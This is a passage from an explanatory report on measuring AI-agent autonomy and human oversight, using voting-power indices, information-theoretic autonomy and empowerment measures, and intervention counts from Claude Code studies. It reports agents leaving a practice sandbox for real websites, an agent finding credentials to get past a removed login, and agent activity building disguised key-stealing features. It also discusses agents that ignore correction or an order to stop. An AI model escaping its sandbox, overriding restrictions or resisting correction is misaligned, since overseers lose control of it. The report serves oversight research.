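| Cases | Value of each | Total value | Who settles them | Cases in which the agent is pivotal | Money in those cases |
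|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | $20 | $1,200 | The agent | 60 | $1,200 |
| 25 | $200 | $5,000 | A rule | 0 | $0 |
| 15 | $2,000 | $30,000 | A reviewer, who imposes her own answer in 40% | 9 | $18,000 |
| **100** | | **$36,200** | | **69** | **$19,200** |

The agent is pivotal in 69 per cent of cases but controls only 53 per cent of the money. About 94 per cent of that money ($18,000 of $19,200) is in cases that go to the reviewer, so an auditor who counted only unreviewed refunds would conclude that the agent controls 3 per cent of the total.

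Most of the result therefore depends on the reviewer's habits. The agent would control 3 per cent of the money if she always imposed her own answer, and 86 per cent if she always accepted the agent's.

The shop's records would not show these habits directly. Suppose the reviewer reaches the same answer as the agent in half of the six cases, out of fifteen, that she works out herself. The records would then show only three changed proposals. Anyone who assumed that the agent had decided all the unchanged cases would put its share of the money at 70 per cent instead of 53.

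The shares also add up to more than 100 per cent. The reviewer could have changed the outcome in all fifteen of her cases, which contain 83 per cent of the money, and the rule's author controls another 14 per cent. Adding the agent's 53 per cent brings the total to 150, because when the reviewer passes the agent's answer, either of them could have changed the outcome, so the money counts towards both shares.

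### What voting-power measures capture

Political scientists faced a similar problem in measuring the power of committee members long before it came up in software. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, trace the first proper study of voting power to Lionel Penrose in 1946. The Penrose measure is the probability that a voter could reverse the outcome by changing their vote, if everyone votes independently and at random. The better-known Banzhaf index divides each voter's Penrose measure by the total for all voters, so the shares add up to 1.

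These measures separate influence from luck. Between 1958 and 1972, Luxembourg had a vote in the European Community's Council of Ministers, but under the main voting rule its vote could never change the result, so its Penrose measure was zero. If every member had voted at random, Luxembourg would still have been on the winning side half the time. Similarly, an agent whose proposals usually match the final outcome may have no influence on it.

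Suppose an agent and a reviewer must both approve a refund before it goes out. Each can change the outcome only if the other votes yes, which happens half the time under random voting, so each has a Penrose measure of 1/2 and a Banzhaf index of 1/2. When *n* parties must all agree, each has a Banzhaf index of 1/*n*, which matches the formula based on Barber and Martin's work on shared decisions.

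The Penrose measure is more informative than the Banzhaf index when the number of reviewers changes. Suppose three engineers can approve a deployment that an agent proposes. If any one approval is enough, the agent's Penrose measure is 7/8 and each engineer's is 1/8. If all three must approve, the agent and each engineer have a measure of 1/8. The Banzhaf index can stay the same despite such changes, so Felsenthal and Machover advise against using it to compare rules. In a committee of three, it is 1/3 for each member under both majority rule and unanimity, although each member's Penrose measure is 1/2 under majority rule and 1/4 under unanimity.

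Both measures are designed to describe only a priori power, the power that comes from the voting rule itself. This makes them useful for judging whether a rule is fair, but like Barber and Martin's formula, they cannot show how much each party contributes in practice.

### The power to propose

Equal power scores for the agent and the reviewer are misleading even as a description of the rules, because the agent decides what to propose and the reviewer can only accept or refuse it. Widgrén and Napel (2012) note in *The Power of a Spatially Inferior Player* that traditional indices are not suited to particular decision procedures or to strategic behaviour. The sociologist James Coleman measured the power to prevent action separately from the power to initiate it, but his measures also assume that everyone votes on an existing proposal, and they too give the agent and the reviewer equal scores.

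*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies how much an official gains from the right to propose. In the model, an official such as a school superintendent wants the largest possible budget and makes voters a single offer. If they reject it, a fallback budget applies. The worse the fallback is for the voters, the larger the budget the official can get them to accept.

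The same reasoning applies to a refund. Suppose the reviewer thinks a customer should get $1,000 and dislikes overpaying as much as underpaying. The agent favours large refunds, and if the reviewer refuses its proposal, the customer gets nothing. The reviewer would then accept anything up to $2,000, because $2,000 is no further from $1,000 than zero is. If a refusal instead left the customer with $600, the reviewer would accept no more than $1,400.

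Romer and Rosenthal show that most voters may be better off if the official can impose some taxes without asking them, because this improves the fallback. Similarly, the reviewer might get closer to her preferred outcome if the shop let the agent pay the first $600 without approval. The agent would have more permitted autonomy, but the final refund would be at most $1,400 instead of $2,000.

Napel and Widgrén quantify the proposer's advantage in an example where a proposer makes one offer to five voters and needs four to accept. Each participant's preferred outcome is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the offer fails. They measure how far the outcome moves, on average, relative to a small shift in one participant's preferred outcome. The figure is 0.625 for the proposer and 0.15 for each voter. If the five voters act as a single bloc, the bloc scores 0.75,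 slightly more than the proposer. For one proposer and one reviewer, the same method gives 0.75 for the proposer and 0.5 for the reviewer, whereas the Banzhaf index gives them equal power.

These results assume a single proposal, and Romer and Rosenthal also assume that the proposer knows what the voters want. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2023) drop both assumptions in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*. In their model, a veto holder may refuse an acceptable proposal in the hope of a better one, as a president may do with a bill from Congress. This can remove much of the proposer's advantage. But a refusal also reveals something about the veto holder's preferences, and under some conditions the proposer does about as well as if it could commit to all its offers in advance. Letting an agent resubmit a proposal after a refusal could therefore favour either side.

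If the reviewer would accept either $1,400 or $2,000, the agent's choice of which to propose determines what the customer gets. To capture this advantage of proposing under the definition of retained autonomy, an evaluator has to compare different amounts, not just "pay" and "refuse."

How much the agent decides also depends on whether the gate lets the reviewer write in her own figure. If it does, she can always choose $1,000, and the fallback no longer forces her to accept more. The agent then determines the amount only when she approves its figure without working out her own.

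## Measuring self-determination and influence with information theory

Retained autonomy, the probability that a different proposal would have changed the outcome, is one measure of how much an agent decides. Researchers in artificial life and robotics have built others from information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty that Claude Shannon set out in 1948. Some quantify self-determination, which is how far an agent's own state, rather than its surroundings, determines what it does next. Others quantify influence, which is how much an agent's actions change what happens afterwards. An agent can score highly on one and poorly on the other. For example, a program that follows its own plan inside a sealed sandbox has high self-determination but almost no influence outside the sandbox.

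### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain a result is before anyone sees it. If a variable *X* takes the value *x* with probability *p*(*x*), its entropy in bits is

*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, because its result is easier to guess, and a coin with two heads has none.

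Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another:

*I*(*X*;*Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*),

where *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty about *X* that remains, on average, for someone who knows *Y*. Suppose one person tosses a fair coin and reports the result to another who can't see it. If the reports are always true, they carry 1 bit about the coin. If one report in ten is wrong, they carry 0.53 bits, and if the first person answers at random, they carry nothing.

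Conditional mutual information, *I*(*X*;*Y*|*Z*), is the information *Y* provides about *X* to someone who already knows *Z*. Mutual information is symmetric, so the coin provides as much information about the report as the report does about the coin. It therefore cannot show which of two variables caused the other, which is a problem for several of the measures below.

### How far an agent's state fixes its next state

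Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy: an information theoretic perspective*, proposed two measures of self-determination. Let *S* be the agent's present state, *S′* its next state and *E* the state of its environment. The measures are

*A\** = *I*(*S′*;*S*) and *A* = *I*(*S′*;*S*|*E*).

*A\** is the information that the agent's present state carries about its next one. *A* is the information that remains once the environment is known. The full version of *A* uses the environment's history over several steps, not just its present state.

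Bertschinger and colleagues recommend *A* when the agent cannot influence its environment. A program that only copies the weather forecast may stay in the same state for days because the weather does not change, and *A* does not count that as autonomy. They recommend *A\** when the agent fully controls its environment. A robot that arranges its own workshop and then works from the arrangement is following its own earlier decisions, which *A* would wrongly count as outside influence.

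The difference between the measures has its own name, non-trivial informational closure:

*A\** − *A* = *I*(*S′*;*E*) − *I*(*S′*;*E*|*S*).

The last term is the flow of information from the environment into the agent. An agent is informationally closed when this flow is zero, meaning that if you know the agent's present state, knowing the environment as well doesn't help you predict the agent's next state. A clock in a locked box is trivially closed because its state is independent of its surroundings. Closure is non-trivial when the agent's state already contains the information the environment would have supplied, as when a navigator has memorised the map.

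The measures are easiest to compare on agents whose whole state is a single bit, 0 or 1, with each value equally likely.

| How the agent's next state arises | *A\** | *A* | *A\** − *A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent keeps its state, and the environment is unrelated | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The agent copies an environment that changes at random each time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent copies an environment that never changes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
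| The agent keeps its state, and the environment copies the agent | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The agent flips its state when the environment shows 1, and otherwise keeps it | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The third and fourth agents have the same scores, although one follows its environment and the other controls it. In both cases the agent and the environment always agree, so an observer who only watches cannot tell which controls the other. Bertschinger and colleagues therefore define a causal version of their measure for cases in which the evaluator knows how the parts interact. An evaluator could tell these two agents in the table apart by changing each agent's state and seeing whether the environment follows.

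The last agent computes an exclusive or (XOR). Its present state alone doesn't help predict its next one, because the environment is equally likely to flip it or leave it, so *A\** is 0. Someone who also knows the environment can predict the next state perfectly, so *A* is 1 bit. Both figures are correct, although they are as far apart as possible. Bertschinger and colleagues accept that in such cases neither the agent nor the environment causes the result alone.

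*Measuring Autonomy and Emergence via Granger Causality* (Seth, 2010) defines a measure called G-autonomy, based on a statistical idea from economics. One series of data "Granger-causes" another if its past improves forecasts of the other's future. G-autonomy measures how much a variable's own past improves predictions of its future over those made from its environment's past alone. In Seth's simulation of predation, agents became more autonomous in this sense as they evolved. Such forecasting models are easier to fit than full tables of probabilities, but the usual linear ones would miss the XOR agent completely, because neither input has any linear relationship to the result.

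### Evolved agents that succeed in different ways

*Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) investigates whether a measure of autonomy should give the same score to two agents that do the same job equally well. It uses small simulated agents that had to follow a path on which symbols marked the left and right turns. Each agent had a neural network with at most four hidden units between its sensors and its motors, and evolution shaped both the wiring and the function of each unit.

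The task had three versions. In the simplest, each symbol always meant the same turn. In the other two, with two and four symbols, the meanings changed at random between trials, so an agent had to either work them out and remember them or find a slower way round. Albantakis ran evolution 50 times for each version and took one agent from each run. She analysed the 97 agents that completed every training path: 50 from the simplest version, 31 from the second and 16 from the third.

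*A* was close to 0 in the simplest task and about 1 bit in the others when calculated from the agents' recorded activity and the last four steps of sensor input. *A* hardly differed between agents on the same task. The extra bit probably came from agents remembering what a symbol meant, so the measure mainly reflected what the task required.

To calculate the causal version, Albantakis considered every state that a network could be in, including states it never reached during the task. The scores now varied substantially between agents that did the same task equally well, and their correlation with the observed version was 0.70. *A\** was almost redundant. Because these agents contained no randomness, it closely tracked the entropy of their activity, with a correlation of 0.99.

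Albantakis also measured how much the hidden units, as opposed to the sensors, directly caused each agent's movements. This measure varied widely and did not correlate with the other measures of autonomy. An agent's control over its own internal state is therefore a poor guide to whether its actions have internal causes.

She concludes that implementation matters, and that two systems with equivalent behaviour may differ widely in autonomy. This follows if autonomy is a property of an agent's internal mechanisms. Implementation matters less for measuring what a constrained agent can bring about, because two agents that would respond identically to every possible input have the same influence. But successful agents may have responded alike only in the situations that evaluators tested, and a difference in structure could be an early sign that they will behave differently in others.

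### How the measures change as agents learn

Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, tracked the same measures while agents learned from rewards. They also split the information about an agent's next state into four parts:

- information that only the agent's present state carries
- information that only the environment carries
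- shared information, which either one supplies
- synergistic information, which is available only to someone who knows both.

*A* is the agent's unique information plus the synergy, and *A\** is its unique information plus the shared part. Informational closure is then the shared part minus the synergy, so it is negative when the synergy is larger, as in the XOR case, where all the information is synergistic.

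In the first experiment, an agent moved around a grid of 25 squares and collected food that appeared in the corners. It gained 10 points for reaching food and lost 1 for each move. Ingel and colleagues defined its internal state as the set of corners it was heading for. Shared information rose during training because the agent's destination increasingly matched the food's location. The autonomy measures fell as the agent approached the best strategy. When food rarely disappeared, the best strategy was always to go after it, and the agent's unique information dropped to zero. Ingel and colleagues suggest that good strategies are more restrictive, so an agent that has learned exactly what to do has less to determine for itself.

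In the second experiment, agents had to reproduce a repeating pattern of three symbols, which the environment sometimes hid. The researchers tried eleven probabilities of hiding the pattern, from 0 to 1, and trained 30 agents at each. When the pattern was hidden at most half the time, *A* made up only a small part of the total information about the agent's next memory state. When it was hidden more often, the agents had to rely on memory, and *A* made up most of the total. The number of bits in *A* fell, but its share rose because the total fell even faster. Anyone who reports such a measure should therefore give both the number of bits and the share.

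The researchers then made a fifth of the visible symbols wrong. The agents' unique information under normal conditions predicted success in this noisy version better when the pattern was usually hidden, which is some evidence that the measure detects real reliance on memory. A second test replaced the pattern with a new one. The measures had no interesting relationship to success in this test, because most agents copied the new pattern when they could see it and produced the old one when they couldn't.

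### Two coins and a gate

These measures also apply to an agent behind an approval gate. Suppose one fair coin flip decides whether the agent proposes a payment, and a second, independent flip decides whether the gate is open. The payment goes out only if the agent proposes it and the gate is open.

A payment goes out a quarter of the time, so the outcome has an entropy of 0.811 bits. Someone who knows only the proposal is certain of the outcome when there is no proposal, and faces even odds when there is one. On average, half a bit of uncertainty remains, so the proposal alone gives 0.311 bits. By the same reasoning, so does the gate alone. Together they give the full 0.811 bits. The separate figures add up to only about 0.62 bits, so the remaining 0.19 bits are available only to someone who knows both.

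If the proposal is the agent's state, the gate is its environment and the payment is the next state, then *A\** is 0.311 bits, *A* is 0.5 bits and closure is −0.189 bits. Closure is negative, as with XOR, because the agent and the gate jointly determine the outcome. In the next table, the agent's coin stays fair and only how often the gate is open varies.

| Chance that the gate is open | Proposal alone (*A\**) | Gate alone | Both together | Proposal, once the gate is known (*A*) |
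|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.758 | 0.093 | 0.993 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.052 | 0.186 | 0.286 | 0.1 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*A* equals the chance that the gate is open. This is also the agent's retained autonomy, because changing the proposal changes the outcome exactly when the gate is open. *A\** is lower than *A* whenever it is uncertain whether the gate is open. An auditor with records of proposals and payments but not of the gate's state could calculate only *A\**, and would underestimate how much the agent decides.

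But *A* matches retained autonomy only because the agent's coin is fair. In general, *A* is the probability that the gate is open times the entropy of the proposal. Suppose the gate is always open and the agent proposes a payment 99 per cent of the time. The entropy of the proposal is then only 0.08 bits, so *A* and *A\** are both 0.08, even though the agent settles every case. A predictable agent gets a low score on measures like these however much power it has, because its proposals have little entropy.

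The gate's figure has the same weakness. A gate that never opens blocks every payment, but it carries no information about the outcome because the outcome is always the same.

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) also applies information theory to agents under human supervision. It describes an agent by four quantities, including executive autonomy (the degree to which it acts outside the scope of human approval) and epistemic autonomy (the degree to which it forms beliefs independently of its supervisors). It later multiplies these two, so the combined score is zero for an agent that reaches its own conclusions but needs approval for everything, and also for one that needs no approval but takes all its beliefs from its supervisor. The second result is hard to accept for an agent that can make payments, since it can still lose money by acting on a belief someone else supplied.

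### Empowerment

One solution to the problem of the predictable agent is to ask what it could do instead of what it usually does. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), call this empowerment. They treat the world as a communication channel, like a telephone line. The agent sends a message by acting and receives it later through its sensors. Empowerment is the channel's capacity, the most information that could get through if the agent chose its actions for that purpose:

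Empowerment = max *I*(*actions*; *later observation*),

where the maximum is over all the ways of distributing probability among the possible sequences of actions. Because of the maximum, the agent's actual habits no longer matter. The agent that proposed a payment 99 per cent of the time has an empowerment of 1 bit when the gate is always open, because it could have chosen either option freely.

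If each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct outcomes the agent can reach. Eight outcomes give log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If a filter replaces half of the actions with permitted ones, leaving four outcomes, the agent has 2 bits. If the filter instead returns a refusal that the agent can recognise, the refusal counts as a fifth outcome, and empowerment is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits.

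Suppose instead that there is no filter, but a reviewer refuses each action at random with probability *q*, and a refusal looks different from all eight outcomes. Empowerment is then (1 − *q*) × 3 bits, so a reviewer who refuses half of all actions leaves 1.5 bits. If doing nothing is one of the eight outcomes and a refusal looks the same, empowerment falls to 1.40 bits, because the agent can no longer tell a refusal from its own decision to do nothing.

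The logarithm makes large restrictions look small. Any filter that removes half of the outcomes reduces empowerment by exactly 1 bit, so an agent that loses 512 of its 1,024 outcomes goes from 10 bits to 9. A reader who sees only that the agent kept 90 per cent of its empowerment may think that the filter did very little.

Klyubin and colleagues describe an agent that can stay still or move one square in any of four directions on an endless grid. In five steps it can reach 61 squares, which gives 5.93 bits. A fixed box blocks some routes and lowers the figure to 5.86 bits at worst. A box that the agent can push raises it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent also controls where the box ends up.

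That increase disappears if the agent's sensors don't show the box. Klyubin and colleagues define empowerment as influence that the agent can perceive, which suits their purpose of giving agents a general motive to keep their options open. The definition works poorly for oversight, because a coding agent that deploys software and never sees the results would have no empowerment over the company's customers, however badly its changes affected them. An evaluator should calculate the capacity using outcomes that people care about, whether or not the agent can observe them.

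Later work has adapted the measure in ways that suit constrained agents. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines "feasible empowerment", which counts only the action sequences that fit within an agent's budget. An evaluator could similarly count only the sequences that a permission list allows. The difference between the restricted and unrestricted figures would then measure, in bits, how much empowerment the restrictions remove. Klyubin and colleagues fix the whole sequence of actions in advance, whereas *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) lets each action depend on everything that has happened so far. This is more realistic when there is a reviewer, because an agent can try something else after a refusal.

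### Influence in both directions

An agent's environment also acts on the agent. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) define plasticity as the extent to which an agent's observations can influence its actions. They prove that an agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment over the agent. They also prove that an agent's plasticity and empowerment can be in tension, so designers cannot always increase both.

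For a supervised agent, the environment includes the supervisor. An agent with no plasticity would carry on in the same way after a refusal, a correction or an order to stop. It might score very well on self-determination, since nothing outside it would affect what it does next. But its supervisor could control it only by physically blocking its actions. *A* may therefore include some autonomy that the supervisor would rather the agent didn't have.

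*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) separates an agent's influence from events that would have happened anyway. If *S* is what the agent observes, *a* its action and *S′* the result, then

*I*(*S*,*a*;*S′*) = *I*(*S*;*S′*) + *I*(*a*;*S′*|*S*).

The first term on the right measures how well the present situation predicts the result, and the second measures what the action adds to that prediction. Suppose a website is about to crash and an agent restarts the server. If the site would have crashed whatever the agent did, the crash was predictable from the situation, and the restart adds nothing.

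### Estimating empowerment for language-model agents

Calculating empowerment exactly requires a list of possible states and the probabilities of moving between them. No such list exists for an agent that browses the web. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) introduces EELMA, a method that estimates a related quantity from records of an agent's work.

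The quantity is effective empowerment, which is the influence an agent exerts through its actual behaviour, without the maximum in Klyubin and colleagues' definition. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, illustrate the difference with a hiker. At the top of a mountain, the hiker could take any of many trails down and has high potential empowerment. Effective empowerment comes from going down different trails on different occasions. For Song and colleagues, it is the average over states of

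*I*(*a*; *s*\* | *s*),

where *s* is the current state, *a* is the agent's action and *s*\* is a state some random number of steps later, with nearer states more likely.

EELMA first turns each page and action into a short list of numbers, so that different descriptions of the same situation get similar numbers. It then trains small neural networks to tell the page that came later in the same run from pages taken from other runs. The networks do this once with only the current page and once with the agent's action as well. The estimate of effective empowerment is the average amount by which adding the action improves the match.

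Song and colleagues validated the method on two games for which they could calculate the true values. One involved moving around a small grid with boxes, and the other was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between rods. The rank correlation between estimated and true values for individual states was between 0.80 and 0.94, where 1 means identical rankings.

They then had a language model reword the descriptions of each state. Simple counting no longer worked well, because it treated every new wording as a new state. Its typical error was 0.302 bits on the grid, against 0.048 for EELMA, and 0.438 on the puzzle, against 0.127. But EELMA is less reliable than it appears from these figures. In another comparison on the reworded puzzle, its average estimate was 0.025 bits when the true value was 0.295.

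Effective empowerment generally rose and fell with task performance in the games. When the researchers stopped telling the agents to reason step by step, the estimate fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 on the puzzle, and the agents also earned less reward. In three of the four areas of WebArena, a set of realistic practice websites, effective empowerment had correlations with reward of between 0.83 and 0.94. These correlations are based on only four models, all of them now well behind the best. Across all four areas together, the correlation was only 0.39, but simpler measures, such as the variety of pages visited, reached at most 0.16.

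The exceptions are informative:

- On shopping tasks, empowerment had no clear relationship to reward. The agents could move around the site well enough, and Song and colleagues suspect that reasoning about prices held them back.
- On a copy of Reddit, the model Qwen2.5-32B scored highly but did its tasks badly. In about 40 per cent of its runs, it had left the practice site for real websites.
- In a customer-service test about retail orders, the smallest model had the highest empowerment. All the models failed nearly every task, and the smaller ones invented invalid commands that produced many different error messages, which EELMA counted as influence.

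The Reddit result is a failure only if empowerment is supposed to predict task success. The measure reacted when the agent left its sandbox, as an evaluator would want when trying to find out how far an agent's influence extends.

Song and colleagues also tested whether the measure changes when an agent gets past a restriction. They removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site, so an agent had to find a username and password on another page and enter them. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, logged in successfully in 137 of 182 runs. Entering valid login details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. Mutual information can't be negative, so the minus sign is an error of the estimator. The method had no prior information that logging in mattered, so it could help a monitoring system find actions that greatly expand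 an agent's reach, including ones nobody had listed in advance.

However, the score depends on what an agent does, so an agent that could guess the password but never tries would look harmless. Effective empowerment is useful for describing an agent's behaviour, but the maximum in Klyubin and colleagues' version is a better guide to what the agent could do if its goals changed.

### Random noise

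A good measure of autonomy shouldn't count random behavior as autonomy. If an agent's state is a fresh coin toss each time, its present state doesn't help predict its next one, so *A* and *A\** are both zero. But if the agent tosses a coin once and remembers the result, *A* is 1 bit for as long as it remembers, because the result persists and didn't come from the environment.

Memory of real events scores lower on *A*. Bertschinger (2009) reports a close relationship between measured autonomy and memory, but if *A* accounts for enough of the environment's history, anything the agent learned from the environment no longer counts. Albantakis warns that *A* may then capture only random noise inside the system. She argues against discounting memory altogether, because memory frees an agent from having to react to whatever is in front of it. A customer-service agent that remembers a complaint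 from last week and acts on it seems more autonomous than one that flips a coin and sticks with the result.

Noise affects the influence measures differently. Random events in the environment lower empowerment, because the agent can be less sure what its actions will do. Random actions can raise effective empowerment. An agent that picks one of eight reliable actions at random has 3 bits, while an agent that always picks the best action in each state has 0, because anyone who knows the state knows the action. In Song and colleagues' games, randomly chosen goals kept the agents' actions varied. An evaluator who gave an agent the same goal every time could find that the agent's measured influence fell as it became more competent.

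### Where the agent ends

All these measures require a boundary between the agent and its environment. Bertschinger and colleagues first took this boundary for granted but later questioned it. For software agents, the boundary is often a matter of choice. For example, a coding agent may consist of a language model, a file of notes, a filter and a set of tools. An evaluator could reasonably count the notes as part of the agent's memory or as part of the environment it reads.

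The choice can change the result more than the constraint does. In the example with two coins, the proposal alone gives 0.311 bits about the payment. If the evaluator counts the gate as part of the agent, the combined system's state gives all 0.811 bits, and nothing outside it has any influence. A company that describes its product as "the model with its safety filter" and an auditor who tests the model alone could therefore publish very different figures for the same deployment.

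Empowerment has the same problem when the constraint is a person. An agent with eight possible actions and a reviewer who refuses half of them at random has 1.5 bits of empowerment. Together, the agent and reviewer can bring about any of the eight outcomes or a refusal, which gives log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits, however often the reviewer refuses. The joint figure measures what the organisation can do without showing who within it decides.

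Albantakis adds that some measures of closure may give similar results for one unified system and for two independent systems that an evaluator has grouped together. This could matter for a company that runs many agents, because a single figure for the group would not show whether the agents act as a unified system.

### What bits leave out

Information theory is designed to leave out what messages mean, so empowerment doesn't measure how much a choice matters. An agent that can choose any of eight colours for a button has 3 bits of empowerment over the button, while an agent that can choose whether to delete a hospital's records has only 1 bit over the records.

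The same effect occurs with constraints. Suppose one of an agent's eight possible outcomes is a disaster and the other seven are harmless. A filter that replaces only the disastrous action with a harmless one leaves log₂ 7 = 2.81 of the original 3 bits, a loss of 0.19. A filter that removes four harmless outcomes loses a full bit, about five times as much, even though it doesn't prevent the disaster.

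Ji and colleagues show that when states vary continuously, a position can give an agent unlimited empowerment but almost no ability to increase its reward. When the agent has a finite number of possible states and every kind of reward is equally likely, they prove that higher empowerment guarantees a certain ability to adapt to new tasks. This guarantee fails if some kinds of reward are more likely than others, as they normally are outside a mathematical model. Song and colleagues similarly note that a job seeker may negotiate better with one strong offer than with several poor ones.

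As with retained autonomy, an evaluator could add weights for how much is at stake. But the weights would have to come from someone's judgement about harm, since they can't be derived from the agent's actions, observations or probabilities.

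## Counting interventions while agents work

Measures from information theory require a model of the agent's surroundings or many comparable runs. Companies that deploy agents often have neither, but they have logs of when an agent started and stopped, which tools it used and when a person stepped in. An intervention occurs whenever a person approves, corrects, stops or takes over an agent's work while it is under way. Counting interventions takes little effort and works on real deployments. But logs record only what happened, and retained autonomy depends on what would have happened if the agent had proposed something else.

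### How long Claude Code works before it stops

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on data from Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions, and on single tool calls by agents that customers had built on Claude. A tool call is one use of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message.

In Claude Code, the researchers measured turn duration, the time from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

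This rise was steady across model releases. If better models had been the only cause, each release should have produced a jump, so Anthropic suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also contributed. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people may have returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

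Turn duration is a poor substitute for a count of decisions. Anthropic sells a version of one model that produces output 2.5 times faster. If output speed were the only limit, that version would finish a 45-minute turn in 18 minutes while making the same decisions. Waiting half an hour for a stuck program also adds half an hour to the turn.

Anthropic counted interventions in its own staff's sessions and found that the average fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes it less likely that staff had stopped paying attention, although they may have learned to write better instructions. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, partly because Claude did well on much longer tasks in outside capability tests.

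### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent among users with around 10 sessions.

As users gain experience, they approve fewer actions but interrupt the agent more often, so an auditor who counted only one of these would get a misleading picture of oversight. Anthropic thinks that experienced users have switched to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. Adding the two counts together can also mislead. If one user approves 40 actions without reading them, and another approves none but stops the agent once as it is about to delete the wrong folder, the first has 40 times as many interventions,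 but only the second has changed the outcome.

Other explanations for the trend exist. Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default at the time, so new users approved many actions partly because they had not changed the setting. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more comfortable with automatic approval from the start than people who gave up early.

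Among customers' agents, 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of steps, so people may be least involved in the tasks where mistakes are hardest to spot.

Claude Code also stops by itself. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic counts these stops as the agent limiting its own autonomy. In 35 per cent of them, the agent offered the user a choice between approaches, and it could presumably have picked one itself. In another 12 per cent, it asked for missing passwords or access, so it probably couldn't have continued. A count of agent-initiated stops includes both kinds, though only the first reflects restraint.

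### Risk and autonomy scores for 998,481 tool calls

Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers' agents and had Claude score each from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 means a mistake would have no consequences, and 10 means it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score means the agent seems to be following explicit human instructions, and a high one means it seems to be operating independently. The researchers then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores.

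| What the agents were doing | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Building hidden ways to steal access keys, disguised as ordinary features | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records for users | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

Most calls carried little risk, while autonomy varied more widely. Claude classified 80 per cent of the calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, 73 per cent as having a human involved in some way, and 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000 calls in the sample, as irreversible.

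The autonomy score measures how closely an agent follows instructions, not how much it decides. An agent that retrieves medical records on request gets a low score, but if nobody checks that it retrieved the right patient's record, its choice still determines what the user sees.

Another limitation is that a model, Claude, did the scoring. The researchers could not read the underlying data because of customers' privacy, although they checked the method on internal data where possible. Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of involvement as upper limits. But the estimates could also be too low, because a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, outside the record Claude saw. Claude also often could not tell real actions from tests. Many of the riskiest calls were probably security exercises, and some of the trades may never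 have taken place.

The sample covers only one company's models over a few months, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering. Because the researchers sampled calls rather than deployments, an agent that edits a file 200 times counts 200 times as much as one that sends a single email. They also could not link calls into sessions, so a harmful plan made of harmless-looking steps would have scored as a series of low-risk actions.

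### Later figures and a new default

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) counts decisions instead of minutes. A model read about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, listed the meaningful decisions in each and attributed every one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each prompt led to about 10 actions, rising to about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions and falling to about 8 when the user made most of the execution decisions.

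These shares are similar to Barber and Martin's measure, which gives an agent a separate score for each goal. But a transcript shows who stated a decision, and someone else may have been able to change it. For example, a user who watches the agent choose a file could have stopped it. The study also leaves out non-interactive use, where a person is least likely to intervene. Anthropic describes this use as a substantial share of activity.

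Intervention counts from before and after August 2026 are also hard to compare. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), auto mode became the default for new sessions on several paid plans on 14 August. Human approvals in those sessions will therefore fall even if the users, tasks and model stay the same. A quarter of interactive sessions were already starting with permission checks bypassed.

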